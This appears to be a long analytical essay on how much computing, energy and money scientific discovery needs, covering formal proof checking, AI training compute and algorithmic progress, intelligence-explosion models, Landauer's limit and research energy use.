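Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took very little computing. Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Assuming a power draw of one kilowatt, that is about 0.05 kilowatt-hours, less than it takes to boil a litre of water. A second, independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 threads. People first had to compile the code, which takes more computing. Even so, dozens had done so by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

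Checking a formal proof takes little computation because every line must follow from the axioms or from earlier lines by fixed rules. The computer goes through the proof once and tests each step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean does this with only a small trusted program called the kernel. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof, provided every step is written out.

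Suppose someone is searching for a 30-step proof and has ten plausible choices at each step. There are then 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. Checking the right sequence, once it is found, means testing only 30 steps. If a mathematician or an AI model can narrow the choices to two at each step, about a billion sequences remain, and the same computer can test them in a second. Training can justify the resources it uses by narrowing the search in this way.

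Checking a proof takes a lot of computation when the proof records a huge search. Rebuilding and verifying the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof takes about 30,000 hours of processor time, nearly as much as finding it. Lean proofs can also contain steps that require long calculations. When Sutherland ran another checker on the 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof, five exceeded the default limit on such calculations and passed only after he raised it.

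Nobody has proved that finding a solution has to be much harder than checking one. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find a proof of a given length. The modern form of the question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. If the two are equal, a computer could find any formal proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. Most researchers expect them to differ, but the question was still open in December 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains.

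Researchers can also be wrong about how hard search is. Many had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Such puzzles could still be hard, because the time needed could grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

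A proof can also describe objects far too large to build or simulate. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports that, according to an AI's reading, the smallest polytope in the Hirsch disproof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. The proof that such polytopes exist is 57 pages long. Particle physicists have no comparable way to avoid building a larger machine.

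### Understanding the proofs

A proof can be checked without people understanding it. Torres writes that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish. OpenAI describes three of its later results as a form of raw research data and has asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

How much human labour AI saves therefore depends on the goal. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running two online collaborations, one on the Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and one on a problem about families of sets in 2015 and 2016. Neither settled its problem, and OpenAI solved both on the same day. AI has replaced years of work by many people if the aim is only to know the answers, but much of the work may remain if the aim is for people to understand why the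 answers are true, though AI could help with that too.

### Short theorems with very long proofs

Some theorems would take a lot of resources to prove with any method, because even their shortest proofs are enormous. For a fixed set of axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory, no computer program can calculate a function f such that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.

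To see why, suppose a program could. A computer could then test any statement of n symbols by calculating f(n), listing every string of up to f(n) symbols, and checking whether any of them was a proof. If none was, the statement would have no proof. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always finish, so there would be a mechanical way to decide whether any given statement is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists, so no such program exists either.

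Gödel's methods, for example, make it possible to construct a sentence G which means "G has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If G had such a proof, it would be false, so if the axioms prove only truths, G has no proof that short and is therefore true. It does have a longer proof, which goes through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none of them is a proof of G. G itself would fit in a printed book, but its shortest proof has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), so no increase in available resources would let anyone write it down.

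The obstacle depends on the axioms. The argument that G is true takes only a few sentences because it assumes that the axioms prove only truths. Adding this assumption as a new axiom allows a short proof of G, and Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. But the new system has its own short theorems that require enormous proofs, and mathematicians have to accept the new axiom without proving it from the old ones.

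### What this means for the theorems people care about

The result about proof length shows that extreme cases exist, but not how common they are among the questions mathematicians ask. Logicians designed G to have no short proof, whereas mathematicians usually choose problems that connect to existing theory, which gives them some hope of a manageable proof. However, Harvey Friedman found a less artificial example, a statement about branching diagrams called trees. It has a fairly short proof from the usual axioms, but every proof of it in a certain weaker system has more symbols than the universe has atoms.

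The Riemann proof doesn't establish the minimum resources needed to prove its theorem either. Its 17 million lines are only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. A much shorter one may exist, since later proofs can be far simpler, as with the four-colour theorem. Length is also a poor guide to the resources needed to find a proof, because a computer can produce a 200-terabyte proof in two days, while a one-page proof may depend on an idea that nobody has for a century.

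Some statements cannot be proved or disproved from the usual axioms. After a long, unsuccessful search, a mathematician or an AI often cannot tell whether a proof is close, far beyond any available resources, or nonexistent. No general rule can determine when to stop, because a computable limit on how long to search would also provide the impossible function f.

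## Research on AI itself

Physical inputs have grown faster in AI research than in any other field. To make a language model, a company trains a neural network to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then usually improves it by rewarding good answers, which is called reinforcement learning. Both stages take huge amounts of arithmetic, and researchers measure the total number of operations, called compute. The compute that companies use to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. By comparison, ECMWF's weather computers became about 48% faster each year between 1978 and 2022.

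### Chips, money and electricity

Most of this growth comes from higher spending, as Epoch AI's other growth rates indicate.

| Quantity | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- |
| Compute for training the leading language models | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in cost accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute.

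The rates for chip sales and performance imply that spending on AI chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If that also grew 1.7-fold a year, it would pass the world's present economic output, about $120 trillion, in about nine years. Longer training runs have helped too, but their length can't keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that training runs for leading models will last about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a company would probably do better to start training later, with newer chips and methods.

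The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. A one-gigawatt site running all year would use 8.8 TWh, about seven times as much as CERN. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that all data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024, an increase of about 15% a year. It projected that electricity use by AI servers would grow about twice as fast. Electricity use therefore grows much more slowly than training compute, partly because newer chips do more operations per joule.

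A single training run uses a modest part of this electricity. An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity and each chip again draws 1.2 kilowatts with cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours and 83 million kilowatt-hours, about what CERN uses in 25 days. The largest run known in July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that this run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On the same assumptions, it used as much electricity as CERN does in four months.

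### Less compute for the same result

Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen quickly through algorithmic progress, which includes better network designs, training methods and data. This progress is hard to measure over long periods because AI models soon master most tests, leaving few that can compare an old model with a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10²³ operations in two years.

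Experiments with small models give a much lower rate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A sixfold yearly gain would have come to more than 46,000-fold over the same period.

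The study covered neither reinforcement learning nor the companies' secret methods, which probably explains part of the gap. The small size of the models may explain more of it, because many improvements help large models most. Patel and Han think new model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Without these designs, very large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Some algorithmic progress therefore gives developers a reason to use more compute, as well as a way to save it.

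Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, believes that algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

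Epoch AI, by contrast, describes AI progress as dominated by scale. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, each contributes about half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, so neither dominates. But Kaplan says that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models. If they have also overestimated it for other recent models, compute has grown more slowly than Epoch AI estimates, and algorithms account for more of the progress.

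Other evidence suggests that growth in training compute has slowed. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Fivefold annual growth from that level would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by 2026, roughly ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning and similar methods improved the model more than a larger pretraining run would have for the same compute.

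### A faster fall in prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported how well 13 of the company's models predict text after pretraining (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, the typical probability of the correct token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute would make the loss fall more slowly over time.

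The record does not show how much of the change came from better algorithms. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could catch up in scale and apply two years of accumulated research at the same time. This would produce a sudden improvement even if the research had advanced steadily.

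Pretraining loss also misses much of the progress that came before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Most of that improvement came after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

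### Cheaper results and larger budgets

Suppose a company spends $60 million on compute to train a model. A year later, its algorithms are six times as efficient and it spends three times as much. If the price of compute stays the same, its position changes as follows:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of training a model as good as the first | $60 million | $10 million |
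| Total spending on compute | $60 million | $180 million |
| Total compute used, relative to the first year | 1 | 3 |
| Models as good as the first that this could train | 1 | 18 |

The cost of a fixed result falls by five sixths while total compute triples. If chips also deliver 1.49 times the performance per dollar, that cost falls to $6.7 million, but total compute rises 4.5-fold. Even if each operation takes a third less energy, the company uses three times as much electricity as before.

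The company trains a better model, rather than retraining the old one for a sixth of the compute, because its customers want a better model and its competitors will soon offer one. Better models also take disproportionately more compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper that Kaplan led, found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and using all 18 models' worth of compute on one model would lower it by about 13%.

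This is the rebound effect again, but it is only part of the explanation. Developers also find better algorithms by running experiments, so larger budgets help produce the efficiency gains.

### Compute outside the final training run

Again assuming 40% use, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Final training runs therefore cannot account for most of the industry's computing.

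*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists other uses of compute. Developers run experiments on algorithms, generate and filter training data, use their own models as coding assistants, answer customers' requests, and check those requests for misuse. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training of models that OpenAI released.

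The size of one training run is therefore a poor measure of the resources a discovery in AI requires. A new algorithm might reduce the final run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, but finding it may have taken thousands of experiments, most of them unsuccessful. Later users of the algorithm only need to do the smaller run.

### Could AI speed up its own research on the same hardware?

AI models now do a growing share of AI research. Each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more or better AI models, which could then find further improvements. Some researchers expect this feedback to produce a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also thinks progress could accelerate without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

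Others argue that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon bring little benefit.

In the simplest economic models, which use the same kind of equation as the chip studies, the outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual measure:

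r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, doubling the total research effort so far doubles efficiency twice. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. The time each doubling takes is then 2^(1/r − 1) times the time the previous one took. If the first takes six months, the next three take:

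| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. No computation can become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall, but a lot of progress could come first. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which allows either outcome.

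Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives one of the most optimistic estimates, a median forecast of a millionfold gain from software in the first year after AI takes over the research. At a rate of sixfold a year, the same gain would take almost eight years.

### When experiments need compute

These calculations assume that research needs only researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that includes experiments:

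software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

With the compute available for research (C) held fixed, ten times the research labour (L), human or AI, speeds up progress only 3.5-fold. Doubling efficiency doubles the labour, which raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

However, better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments the same chips can run, the threshold for r returns to 1. This requires that researchers can keep using smaller experiments. If they have to test ideas on models as large as the ones they plan to release, and those models stay the same size, better algorithms do not free up much compute.

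Tadepalli's formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, though at a worsening rate. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With L and C measured relative to their present amounts, a more general formula for the pace of progress is

(0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Tadepalli's formula. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when labour grows but compute stays fixed.

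| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 | 5.1 times | 390 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 45 times | no limit |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 11 times | 24 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Small differences in the elasticity hardly matter while labour grows tenfold, but they determine what happens after that. Companies could therefore see AI speed up their research considerably and still not know whether the speed-up will continue.

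### Evidence on substitution

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity using data on staff and compute at four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they counted all research compute equally, but close to zero when they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, and so for the compute a full-scale experiment needs. These results are at opposite ends of the table. Settling the dispute with these data requires knowing how large an experiment has to be.

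Small-scale research supports the view that software can advance without more hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By 2025, they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At $3 per chip-hour, a three-minute trial costs about $1.20, so thousands of trials are affordable. By contrast, a trial at 1% of the size of a 10²⁶-operation run would cost about $2 million.

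Those who expect a hardware bottleneck also argue that past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute in a small run but 75% in a run 100,000 times as large. If companies discover such a method and then enlarge their runs, they will credit the whole gain to the algorithm, although much of it would not have occurred on fixed hardware.

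Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for training compute to grow much. In another of his invented examples, a company triples its training compute over a full year and measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. Without the extra compute, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Correcting for this would lower r by about a quarter, which is modest if r is 2 but enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown if r is 1.2. By Davidson's reasoning, the correction would be smaller for measurements made every few months.

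The recent acceleration at Anthropic is also hard to interpret. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute too, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced the method in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

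AI assistance itself is easier to detect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated early in 2026 that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. METR's *Notes* records that in July, Thomas Kwa argued that AI had probably made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as fast, because contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling all research labour without adding compute would speed up software progress by about 46%.

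Even researchers who expect an intelligence explosion treat compute as a constraint. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting work on more capable models to 15% of AI companies' compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosion by a year. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI research could still accelerate as companies add hardware, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

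## What the seven cases share and where they differ

In most of the seven fields, getting the same result now takes fewer resources than it used to, but the field as a whole uses more money, computing or research effort.

| Field | What the resources buy | Unit cost | Total cost or effort | Energy | Physical floor | Best cheaper route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colliders | collision energy, number of collisions | $0.9 billion per TeV for the LHC, $0.3 billion for a 100 TeV ring | $12 billion for the LHC, $30 billion for a 100 TeV ring | 1.1–1.3 TWh a year at CERN, up to 1.8 for the FCC-ee | smaller distances take higher energies | precise tabletop measurements |
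| Telescopes | collecting area, sharpness | down by two thirds per faint star when the diameter doubles, with adaptive optics | up 5.5-fold when the diameter doubles | a few megawatts | diffraction, photons that arrive | better detectors and spectrographs, linked telescopes |
| Computer chips | smaller transistors | factory cost per transistor down 300-fold, 1995–2020 | research effort up 18-fold, 1971–2014 | down 80% per transistor made, up 3.5-fold per wafer | Landauer's limit | specialized, less precise chips |
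| Biology | sequences, structures, trials | genomes down 180,000-fold, 2001–2022; new drugs up 100-fold, 1950–2010 | up for drugs | small for sequence storage and AI prediction, unclear for trials | enough patients to detect an effect | predictions trained on past experiments |
| Weather forecasting | finer detail, more forecasts | an AI ensemble takes a thousandth of the energy of a physical one | computing speed up 28 million-fold, 1978–2022 | up 16- to 32-fold | chaos, at two to three weeks | AI models trained on past weather |
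| Mathematics | search for proofs | $100–1,000 for a typical AI result, no long record | up, to millions of dollars for one proof | up to 4 million kWh for one proof | length of the shortest proof | ideas that shorten the search |
| AI research | training runs, experiments | compute for a fixed ability down sixfold a year | training cost up 3.5-fold a year | up, to about a gigawatt at one site | Landauer's limit | better algorithms and data |

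New drugs are the clear exception. Electricity mostly follows the same pattern as money. Between the LHC's first run and 2018, CERN tripled the amount of data the collider delivers per unit of energy, and it expects another fourfold gain from the current upgrade. It still plans for total consumption to rise to as much as 1.5 TWh a year from 2030.

In AI the two trends are further apart. The energy used per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Those figures would mean at least 15 times as many tasks if the mix of tasks had stayed the same, but many were of new kinds, and generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text query.

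The physical floors also differ in what they limit. Chaos limits how far ahead forecasters can predict, and statistics determines how many patients a trial needs, but neither sets a minimum amount of energy. Physical laws do set minimums for particle collisions and for erasing information, but these are far below today's energy use.

### What drives costs up

Resource needs rise for four main reasons: scientists need more extreme conditions, more signal, larger searches, or more people and trials. The requirements set by physical law differ greatly from case to case.

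Extreme conditions have the clearest energy requirement, because probing shorter distances takes more energetic collisions. Even so, the minimum energy per collision stays small. Physicists expect present ideas of space and gravity to fail at the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A collision that could probe this length would involve about 2 billion joules, roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol.

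The difficulty is concentrating that energy in two particles and making them collide. A plasma collider at 15 TeV would need about 620 megawatts. If the power grew as E^(3/2), as it does when the beams are equally well focused, a Planck-energy machine would need tens of thousands of times the Sun's output, and nearly all of it would go into particles that miss each other. That figure applies to one technique and isn't a physical minimum, but nobody has a design that comes close to the minimum.

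Collecting more signal mainly takes area and time. A faint star supplies the signal's energy, sending a fixed number of photons per second to each square metre of the Earth. Once a detector records nearly all the photons that reach it, astronomers can collect more only with a wider mirror or a longer exposure. No comparable law fixes the telescope's weight, and Keck I weighs less than the Hale Telescope although its mirror is about twice as wide.

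Where the signal comes from repeated measurements, reducing random error a thousandfold takes a million times as many independent particles. Quantum mechanics allows the error to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of particles if they are entangled, meaning that their states depend on each other. A thousand times as many would then be enough. But entanglement is fragile, and experiments have come close to this rate only with small numbers of particles.

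Larger searches take more computation, but nobody has proved how much is necessary for most searches that interest mathematicians and AI researchers. A better idea can remove most of the possibilities before the search begins. So although physical law sets a minimum energy for some individual steps, it doesn't determine how many steps a discovery needs.

Much of the money goes to people and trials, which use little of the energy. Energy accounts for 5 to 10% of CERN's budget when its accelerators are running. The ALMA observatory in Chile cost about €1.25 billion to build and costs €105 million a year to operate, according to *Estimate of the carbon footprint of astronomical research infrastructures* (2022), so 12 years of operation cost about as much as construction. Its power plant can supply up to 7 megawatts, according to *A Sustainable approach to large ICT Science based infrastructures*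 (2014). If electricity cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running the plant at full power all year would cost about $6 million, or roughly a twentieth of the operating budget.

Trials have requirements that no technique can completely remove. Detecting a small effect takes many patients, and directly observing whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years. These requirements make drugs expensive mainly through wages, hospital care and delay.

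### Landauer's limit

Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before. The cell could have started as 0 or 1, and afterwards nobody can tell which by looking at it. But the fundamental laws of physics do not allow two different states of the world to become exactly the same state. The difference has to survive somewhere, and it passes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms as heat. The least heat this can release is

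E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A colder computer needs less energy, at minimum, to erase a bit, but cooling it on Earth doesn't reduce the total. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit releases a hundredth as much heat as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 times that amount of energy to pump the heat back up to room temperature, so the total is the same.

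How far today's computers are from the limit depends on what one counts. An Nvidia H100 uses about 240 million times the limit for one operation, while *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives a factor of a billion for modern computers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a factor of 10¹⁹ for language models. That figure compares all the energy used to generate a token with the limit for about 12 bits of output, so it leaves out every bit the model has to erase while generating the token.

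Ordinary chips store a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) identifies the heat from discharging these capacitors as a main reason chips operate so far above the limit.

Better versions of the same technology can remove only a small part of the gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient standard chips could become. They began with the energy needed to switch a transistor reliably, at least ten times Landauer's limit for one bit, and assumed that a simple 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors and charges a wire for each. Their central estimate is a roughly 200-fold improvement over the H100, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach that point in the early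 2040s. A 16-bit operation would still use about a million times Landauer's limit for one bit.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, but a computer can calculate without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate erases information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible computer could finish a calculation, copy the answer, and then run backwards to return its working memory to its initial state without erasing anything. Such a computation has no known classical minimum energy use, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016).

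Reversible computing faces practical obstacles. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) argues that conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them, where reversible logic saves nothing. It also points out that faster computation requires more energy. A computer could in principle recover that energy after each step, but this usually requires charging its circuits slowly, so it would need more hardware or more time to do the same work.

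The LHC illustrates how small Landauer's limit is. Its experiments collected about 200 petabytes of data in 2024, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ bits. Erasing all of it at the limit would release about 0.005 joules, while CERN used 4.6 × 10¹⁵ joules of electricity that year.

### Science in proportion

The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*, as cited by Switchgear Magazine (2026). CERN used 1.29 TWh in 2024, or about 0.004% of that amount. About 250 laboratories like CERN would together use 1% of the world's electricity.

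Observatories use far less. According to ESO, a solar plant at La Silla in Chile generates 4.75 million kilowatt-hours a year and covers more than half of the site's needs, so the observatory uses less than 9.5 million. Five radio observatories in Australia together used about 7.9 million in a year, based on figures from *The imperative to reduce carbon emissions in astronomy* (2019).

Multiplying a facility's power by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the most electricity it could use in that year. Six of the largest research supercomputers, including LineShine and El Capitan, draw about 181 megawatts together, or at most 1.6 TWh a year. The largest AI data centre by power is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, or at most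 9.1 TWh a year, excluding cooling.

| User | Electricity per year (TWh) | Share of world use in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five Australian radio observatories | 0.008 | 0.00002% |
| La Silla | under 0.01 | under 0.00003% |
| ALMA, at full power all year | 0.06 | 0.0002% |
| CERN, 2024 | 1.29 | 0.004% |
| Six large research supercomputers | 1.6 | 0.005% |
| Largest AI data centre, at full power all year | 9.1 | 0.03% |
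| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 1.5% |

The last row includes far more than research, since data centres also store files, stream films and answer customers' questions. But AI is the only one of the seven fields whose electricity use is already large enough to matter to the world's power supply. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, world demand grew by around 800 TWh in 2025, and data centres accounted for 70 TWh of that growth. The IEA expects their share of world use to double to about 3% by 2030.

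The power of the largest AI site has grown much faster than that, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world uses an average of about 3,600 gigawatts of electric power, and one site would exceed that after another 12 doublings. At the recent pace that would take just under ten years, so the trend has to slow well before then. The largest site now planned for 2028 would have only 2.2 times the power of today's largest.

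Figures for electricity use leave out the steel, concrete and rockets that go into building instruments, but figures for greenhouse gas emissions include more of them. *A vision for ground-based astronomy beyond the 2030s* (2025) puts emissions from observatories on the ground and in space at about 1.2 million tonnes in 2019. That was about 0.002% of the world total of more than 50 billion tonnes. Even with this small share, a study cited in the paper concluded that astronomers would have to reduce the number of their facilities by 3% a year, and clean up existing ones twice as fast, to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement.

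Science accounts for a larger share of world spending. The world spent $2.87 trillion on research and development in 2024, in 2015 prices adjusted for purchasing power, according to the *End of Year Edition* (2025) from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. That was about 2% of world output, up from 1.48% in 2000. Much of this money pays for product development, and businesses finance 78% of research in both the United States and China. The FCC-ee would cost roughly $1.2 billion a year over 15 years, or about 0.04% of world research and development spending.

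Research's share of world output rose by about 1.3% a year (from 1.48% to 2% over 24 years). At that rate, the world would reach Israel's present share, 6.3%, in about 90 years, and research would take up the whole economy in a little over 300. The share must eventually stop rising, but it could keep growing for a long time.

### From history to necessity

Scientists have used more and more resources, but they may not have needed to. Expensive projects are easier to notice than cheap discoveries, so the record overrepresents them. Suppose a field makes 100 frontier discoveries, 10 with expensive instruments and 90 with cheap methods. If historians notice all of the expensive ones but only a tenth of the cheap ones, they will count 10 expensive discoveries and 9 cheap ones. Expensive discoveries will then appear to be more than half of the total instead of a tenth. Colliders and AI are obvious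 cases to study partly because they cost so much.

The record is also biased in the opposite direction. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, so nobody can count the discoveries it would have produced. If some discoveries cost more than any government will pay, they are missing from the record, and frontier science looks cheaper than it is.

Growing wealth explains much of the growth in budgets. According to WIPO, research spending nearly tripled in real terms between 2000 and 2024. If research had kept its 2000 share of world output, spending would still have roughly doubled. A laboratory with a growing budget will usually find a use for the money, so its spending doesn't show the minimum it needed. But the money may still have been necessary. If each discovery needed more than the last, economic growth may have made the later ones affordable.

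Fields whose resources stayed fixed are better evidence. American corn yields kept rising between 1980 and 2008 although research effort hardly changed. LIGO's engineers increased the volume of space they could search about 500-fold without lengthening the detector's arms. Physicists found the Higgs boson with the LHC running at about a fifth of the energy planned for the cancelled American collider, although later than they might have. All three advances still took money, but they didn't require the growth in effort or size that the general trend would suggest.

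Those who think growth is necessary can answer that many low-resource methods depend on earlier resource-intensive ones. AlphaFold was trained on results from decades of laboratory experiments, and AI weather models on decades of satellite data. On this view, the resources needed to make a prediction are a poor measure of those needed for the discovery.

That is a good reason to count the earlier spending, but it doesn't show that spending must keep growing. Biologists paid for the protein archive once, and DeepMind used it to predict 200 million structures. The archive would be evidence of growing needs only if each new advance required a much larger one. Some advances may, such as predicting climate conditions that no past measurement covers. Physicists searching for the electron's dipole moment, by contrast, set their limit without an archive of collider data, though they rely on theories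 tested at colliders to interpret the result.

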